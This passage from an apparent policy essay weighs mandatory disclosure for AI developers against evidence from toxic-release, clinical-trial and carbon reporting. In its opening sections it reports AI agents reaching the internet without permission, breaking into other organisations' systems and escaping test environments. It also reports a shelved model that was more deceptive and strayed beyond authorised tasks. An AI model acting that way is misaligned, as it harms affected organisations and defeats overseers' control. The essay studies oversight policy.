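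OpenAI announced the pause after it had ended, so outsiders could not have checked it while it was happening. The pause was also only partial, because some other research resumed under stricter controls.

A second restriction followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It moved work on Astra to more secure systems and told the public the same day, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In September OpenAI reported that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% in the week after the restriction. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

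These percentages imply that the total allocation fell by about 2.3%. If Astra originally had A chips and the other models had B, the others gained 0.172B, which was 85% of Astra's loss of 0.592A, so B was about 2.9 times A. For every 100 chips originally allocated, Astra's allocation therefore fell from about 25.5 to 10.4, while the other models' rose from 74.5 to 87.3, leaving a total of 97.7.

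So OpenAI could have truthfully announced that it had cut work on its most dangerous model by more than half, while the total computing power used for this kind of research fell by about 2%. The restriction may have worked well as a security measure, because its purpose was to keep one risky model in a safer place. But it did very little to slow the research, and anything researchers learned from the other models could later help them train Astra.

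This matters a lot for proposals to slow AI development. A company that agrees to pause a named model, or a class of models, can move its chips and staff to whatever the agreement leaves out. Anyone judging a slowdown would need to compare the total chips and staff used across all models before and after. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this happened in a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company complying reluctantly would presumably find more substitutes.

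The figures cover only one week, though, and the starting point was unusual. OpenAI had shut down part of its training system on 20 July and was gradually restoring it, so some of the rise in other work might have happened anyway. Most of the Astra-class experiments just before 7 August were tests of new security measures, which is not how a company normally uses its best model. OpenAI wrote only that the pattern was consistent with substitution, although researchers had also told it that they had found other uses for the chips.

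Outsiders know about the shift only because OpenAI published it in the same post as its research figures. No law required OpenAI to do so, and the numbers made its restrictions look less impressive. Readers could not have learned from the August announcement alone that most of the computing power had moved elsewhere.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The second problem resembles what went wrong in July.

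OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, but customers did not wait long for a replacement, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Outsiders cannot tell from the shelving whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 internally or what happened to the chips set aside for it. A model that fails its tests and stays inside the company may never get a system card, even though its results would be among the most useful to read.

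### What a legal deadline would have changed

If every developer had been required to report such breaches within 15 days of discovery, Google's would most clearly have come out sooner. Google would have had to report them by about mid-August, roughly a month before the press did. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, Anthropic's report on its first three incidents and AISI's report all came within a week of discovery. The dates needed for this comparison are missing for Meta and for Anthropic's fourth incident.

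California's rule would probably have forced few of these disclosures, because nobody died or was injured. OpenAI's incident is the most likely to fall under the exception for deceptive models, and OpenAI would find it hard to play down the risk after calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. But the report would have been confidential, so the public would still have depended on OpenAI's blog.

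An early report that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission could have done the most good, but nobody made one. If the reporting deadline had been counted from when OpenAI's staff first saw this happen, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule limited to harm would not have required it, because there was no known victim yet. Requiring companies to report every escape from a test environment would have covered it, but would also produce many reports about trivial events, and someone in government would need to be able to tell which ones mattered.

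In a letter to Meta in August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal "testing standards, containment requirements, and disclosure obligations" for tests of frontier models. The simplest obligation to write would be to tell the affected organisation within a day or two, since it has to change its passwords and find out what the intruder took. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after discovering its first incidents. It is still not known when Meta and Google notified the companies whose systems their models had broken into.

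## What disclosure achieved in other industries

Nobody can yet measure whether disclosure makes AI companies safer, because there are only a dozen or so frontier developers and the ones that publish little differ from the rest in many other ways. Researchers have far more data from other industries, where thousands of factories, clinical trials and listed companies have been required to publish figures. Economists also have a theory of when companies will publish bad news voluntarily.

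### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, in principle, voluntary disclosure can reveal everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning, known as the unravelling argument. The company with the best news publishes it. Silence then looks a little worse, so the company with the second-best news publishes too, and so on.

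Suppose five firms have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the most dangerous. Buyers know the range but not each firm's risk, and they pay less to firms they believe are more dangerous. If no firm discloses its risk, buyers treat each one as a 3.

| Firms that have published | Average risk of the silent firms | Safest silent firm | Does it gain by publishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Yes |
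| 1 | 3.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 | No, buyers already know |

This works only if publishing doesn't harm a firm, buyers can check what it publishes, and they know that every firm has measured its risk. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia examined what happens when publishing does harm a firm, for instance because rivals learn from it. Suppose the harm is equivalent to 1.2 extra points of perceived risk. Firms 1 and 2 still publish. But buyers would treat firm 3 as a 4 if it stayed silent, while publishing would leave it as badly off as a 4.2, so it stays silent, as do firms 4 and 5.

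Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also fails if outsiders can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten firms, two at each level of risk from 1 (lowest) to 5, and only one of each pair has measured its risk. The firms that know their risk is 1, 2 or 3 publish it. Seven firms stay silent: the five that never measured and the two that know they are at 4 and 5. The average risk of the silent firms is 24 / 7, or about 3.4, so the two that know their risk look safer by staying silent than they would by publishing.

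Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in the late 1990s. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) summarises a study of the restaurants' revenue. Where restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Where display was voluntary, revenue rose by only 3.3% at the A restaurants, and the C restaurants did not do significantly worse than the A restaurants. One possible reason is that customers who saw no card assumed nobody had inspected the restaurant.

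Dye's explanation also fits an AI company that publishes nothing, and a few companies publish almost nothing. Outsiders don't know whether such a company tested its model for dangerous abilities and disliked the results, or never ran the tests. Worse, the company has a reason not to run them, since it can't be accused of hiding what it never measured. If a law made every developer run the same tests, a company could no longer say it had no results to publish, even if publication stayed voluntary.

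Verrecchia's explanation also fits AI companies, because details of how a company trains or protects its models could help competitors and attackers. A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. For example, news that an AI company's research is running twice as fast as before would please an investor but alarm a regulator. And where outsiders can't check claims, a dangerous company can say its risk is low, so a disclosure is weak evidence of safety and a company loses little by staying silent.

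### Toxic chemicals

In 1986, after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law requiring certain American factories to report publicly each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water or land. The programme, called the Toxics Release Inventory, sets no limit on the releases.

Reported releases fell by more than 50% between 1988 and 1999, according to research that Fung and colleagues review. The drop was 37% in the first five years and 10% in the next five. Companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. In one study, 40 companies that had suffered heavy press coverage and large share-price falls later cut their releases by 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other companies in the same industries. That gap probably exaggerates the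 effect of the bad publicity, because companies with an unusually bad first year would tend to improve anyway.

Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts almost a year before the public saw any numbers. A disclosure rule can therefore change behaviour before anyone reads the disclosures, as long as managers expect people to read them.

But it is hard to know how much of the reduction the inventory caused. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that data exist only for factories that had to report, so researchers can't see what would have happened without the programme. The economist Linda Bui used differences between states' pollution rules to study oil refineries, and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but did not cause it alone.

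Some of the reported reduction may not have happened. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when factories reported large drops in emissions. Some companies had made what Fung and colleagues call "paper reductions" by changing how they estimated or defined their releases.

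Measuring releases in pounds also gave companies a poor target. Suppose a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 200 pounds of another that is ten times as toxic. Its reported releases fall by 80%, but their total toxicity doubles. Journalists often made this worse by ranking the "worst polluters" by weight. An AI company that has to publish a single number, such as the share of its code that AI writes, would be similarly tempted to improve the number rather than what it is meant to measure.

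The inventory also affected ordinary people's choices less than its supporters had hoped. Fung and colleagues report that most home buyers, job seekers and investors did not consider the figures, and that the figures had no apparent effect on house prices. Legislators and environmental regulators used the figures heavily, because they had wanted stricter rules for years but lacked the data to justify them.

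### Clinical trials

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes the three that went well can make a useless drug look effective. A 2007 American law addresses this by making sponsors register many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must then post summary results within a year of finishing the main data collection.

The duty seems to have made a large difference to how companies reported the trials they used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials, which the law did not cover, and for all 41 of the later trials, which it did. Among the earlier trials, 29 did not have a positive result. Ten of these never appeared in a journal, and seven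 appeared with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the later trials lacked a positive result, and one of those was published with a misleading interpretation. Six trials is a small sample, and a company seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an unusually strong reason to obey the FDA's rules.

Reporting can be far worse where no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in 2020 that about 90% of the universities' trials whose results were due had none on the American site, and that the law appeared to cover only four of those trials. Some universities may have published their findings elsewhere, so the figure may overstate how much they left unpublished.

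The FDA has barely used its power to punish. The maximum fine is $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, so a sponsor that let fines build up for a year could owe about $5.4 million for a single trial. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that when campaigners petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines, it refused but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

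In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of the trials it considered very likely to fall under the law still had no public results (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). On 30 March it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). It followed up in October with noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

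A law that has apparently never led to a fine has still got results posted for about 70% of the clinical trials it covers. This is some reason for optimism about California's AI law, under which the state has not announced any penalties either. But 30% is a lot of missing evidence, especially if those trials had disappointing results. The posted results aren't always reliable either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between ClinicalTrials.gov and the journal article for 74% of the late-stage trials it checked.

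Registration may be the part of the law that is most useful for AI. Because sponsors have to announce a trial near its start, outsiders can see which results are missing. This largely solves Dye's problem, since everyone knows that the sponsor has, or should have, something to disclose. The FDA was not publicly tracking compliance, so a team at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public list of overdue trials.

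AI developers could likewise register their main safety tests before running them, with a date for the results. If a company then shelved a model after a bad result, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would at least see that a test had no published outcome. The register would have to include models that are never released, but the details of dangerous tests could stay confidential.

### Carbon emissions

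Carbon reporting allows a more direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Many companies report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), a voluntary scheme with no binding reporting standards. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies incorporated there to include in their annual reports the total emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy.

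*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these British companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others', a difference the study attributed to the new rule, with no significant change in profit margins.

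The study is more convincing than most work on toxic releases because it has a comparison group and does not rely on what companies chose to say. Its data came from the EU's emissions trading system, in which accredited outsiders verify the emissions of each industrial site. The system collected the data the same way before and after 2013.

Each site's emissions were already public and could be added up, and more than two thirds of the 24 companies already reported to the CDP. The rule still seems to have had an effect, which suggests that it matters where and how information appears. Investors read annual reports, and directors who are reckless about the new duty can be fined. Downar and colleagues also cite a study by Grewal that included only companies already reporting to the CDP. The British ones reported larger cuts after 2013 than those the rule did not cover, so the voluntary scheme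 had apparently not achieved everything disclosure could.

The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) put the reduction at 14% to 18%, depending on the method. The sample was small, at 24 companies. Companies may also have moved some of the pollution instead of preventing it. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (2024) found that British companies' reported emissions fell after the rule, while estimates of their suppliers' emissions, which the rule left out, rose. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, other models took up most of the freed chip capacity.

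### When publication changes decisions

Fung and colleagues explain these mixed results with what they call an action cycle. A company publishes information, people use it to make different choices, and the company notices and changes what it does. The cycle can break at any step. They argue that it usually works only if the information becomes part of decisions people already make routinely. To do so, it must concern something they care about and reach them at the right time, in a form they understand. The company must also have a reason to respond.

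They judged American mortgage reporting highly effective because it met these conditions. Banks have to publish whom they lend to, by race, income and neighbourhood. Community groups used the figures to accuse particular banks of discrimination. Regulators also considered the figures when a bank asked to merge, so a bank with a poor record risked being refused.

Two other disclosure systems failed. American companies must generally give workers 60 days' notice before closing a large plant, but by then it is usually too late to change the decision, and many workers have little experience looking for a job. Some states published death rates for hospitals or surgeons, but few patients used them. People often choose a hospital once, in a hurry, from the few that their insurance covers.

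Fung and colleagues also rated the Los Angeles restaurant grades highly effective, partly because researchers had linked them to a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. The original researchers disputed this, and Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The grades may well have changed where people ate, but it is much less clear that they reduced food poisoning.

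Most AI disclosures don't inform any routine decision. A 186-page Risk Report is useful to METR and a few other specialists, but a bank choosing an AI supplier is unlikely to read it, and no American agency has to approve a new model. The mortgage case suggests tying disclosures to something AI companies already need from others. A government department could refuse to buy models from developers that had not published specified safety figures, or an insurer could charge those developers more.

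### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of the experience above should carry over to AI companies, which have similar reasons to make a published number look good, move activity to places a rule doesn't cover, and ignore deadlines nobody enforces. The comparison is weaker for measuring the danger itself.

| | Toxic and carbon emissions | Clinical trials | Catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
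| Unit of measurement | Pounds, or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Outcomes defined for each trial | None that companies agree on |
| How outsiders can check | Air monitors and accredited verifiers | Comparing the register with journal articles | Mostly through reviewers the company lets in |
| How often the harm or result occurs | Continuously, at thousands of sites | Once per trial, across thousands of trials | Perhaps once |

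Downar and colleagues could detect an 8% change because factories emit carbon every year. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, and disclosure also reduced it by 8%, to 0.92%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 90.4% to 91.2%. That reduction would matter a great deal, but researchers who observed ten years without a catastrophe would learn almost nothing about whether the disclosures had helped.

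Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise governments to look for alternatives to disclosure when there are no agreed measures, when they can't communicate a risk clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to oversee disclosure. All three problems apply to catastrophic risk from AI. They suggest that a ban may work better for hazards the public should not have to accept at all, such as mercury in food.

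This is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but it applies less to some of what an AI company might publish. Companies could report how often models escape from test environments, what share of code changes people review, and what share of planted attacks a monitor misses. These events are frequent enough to count, and regulators could define the measures once and compare companies every quarter. But nobody has measured how these numbers relate to the risk of a catastrophe. A company could improve all of them and still miss the problem that mattered, much as a factory could release fewer pounds of chemicals but more poisonous ones.

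Other industries also had time to fix their rules. American financial reporting began after the crash of 1929, and Congress strengthened it more than seventy years later, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Fung and colleagues consider such corrections essential, because companies keep finding loopholes and many flaws show up only after a system has been running for a while. AI regulators may not get a chance to fix the rules after the worst failure. They can learn from smaller ones, such as the break-ins of 2026, but only if companies report them.
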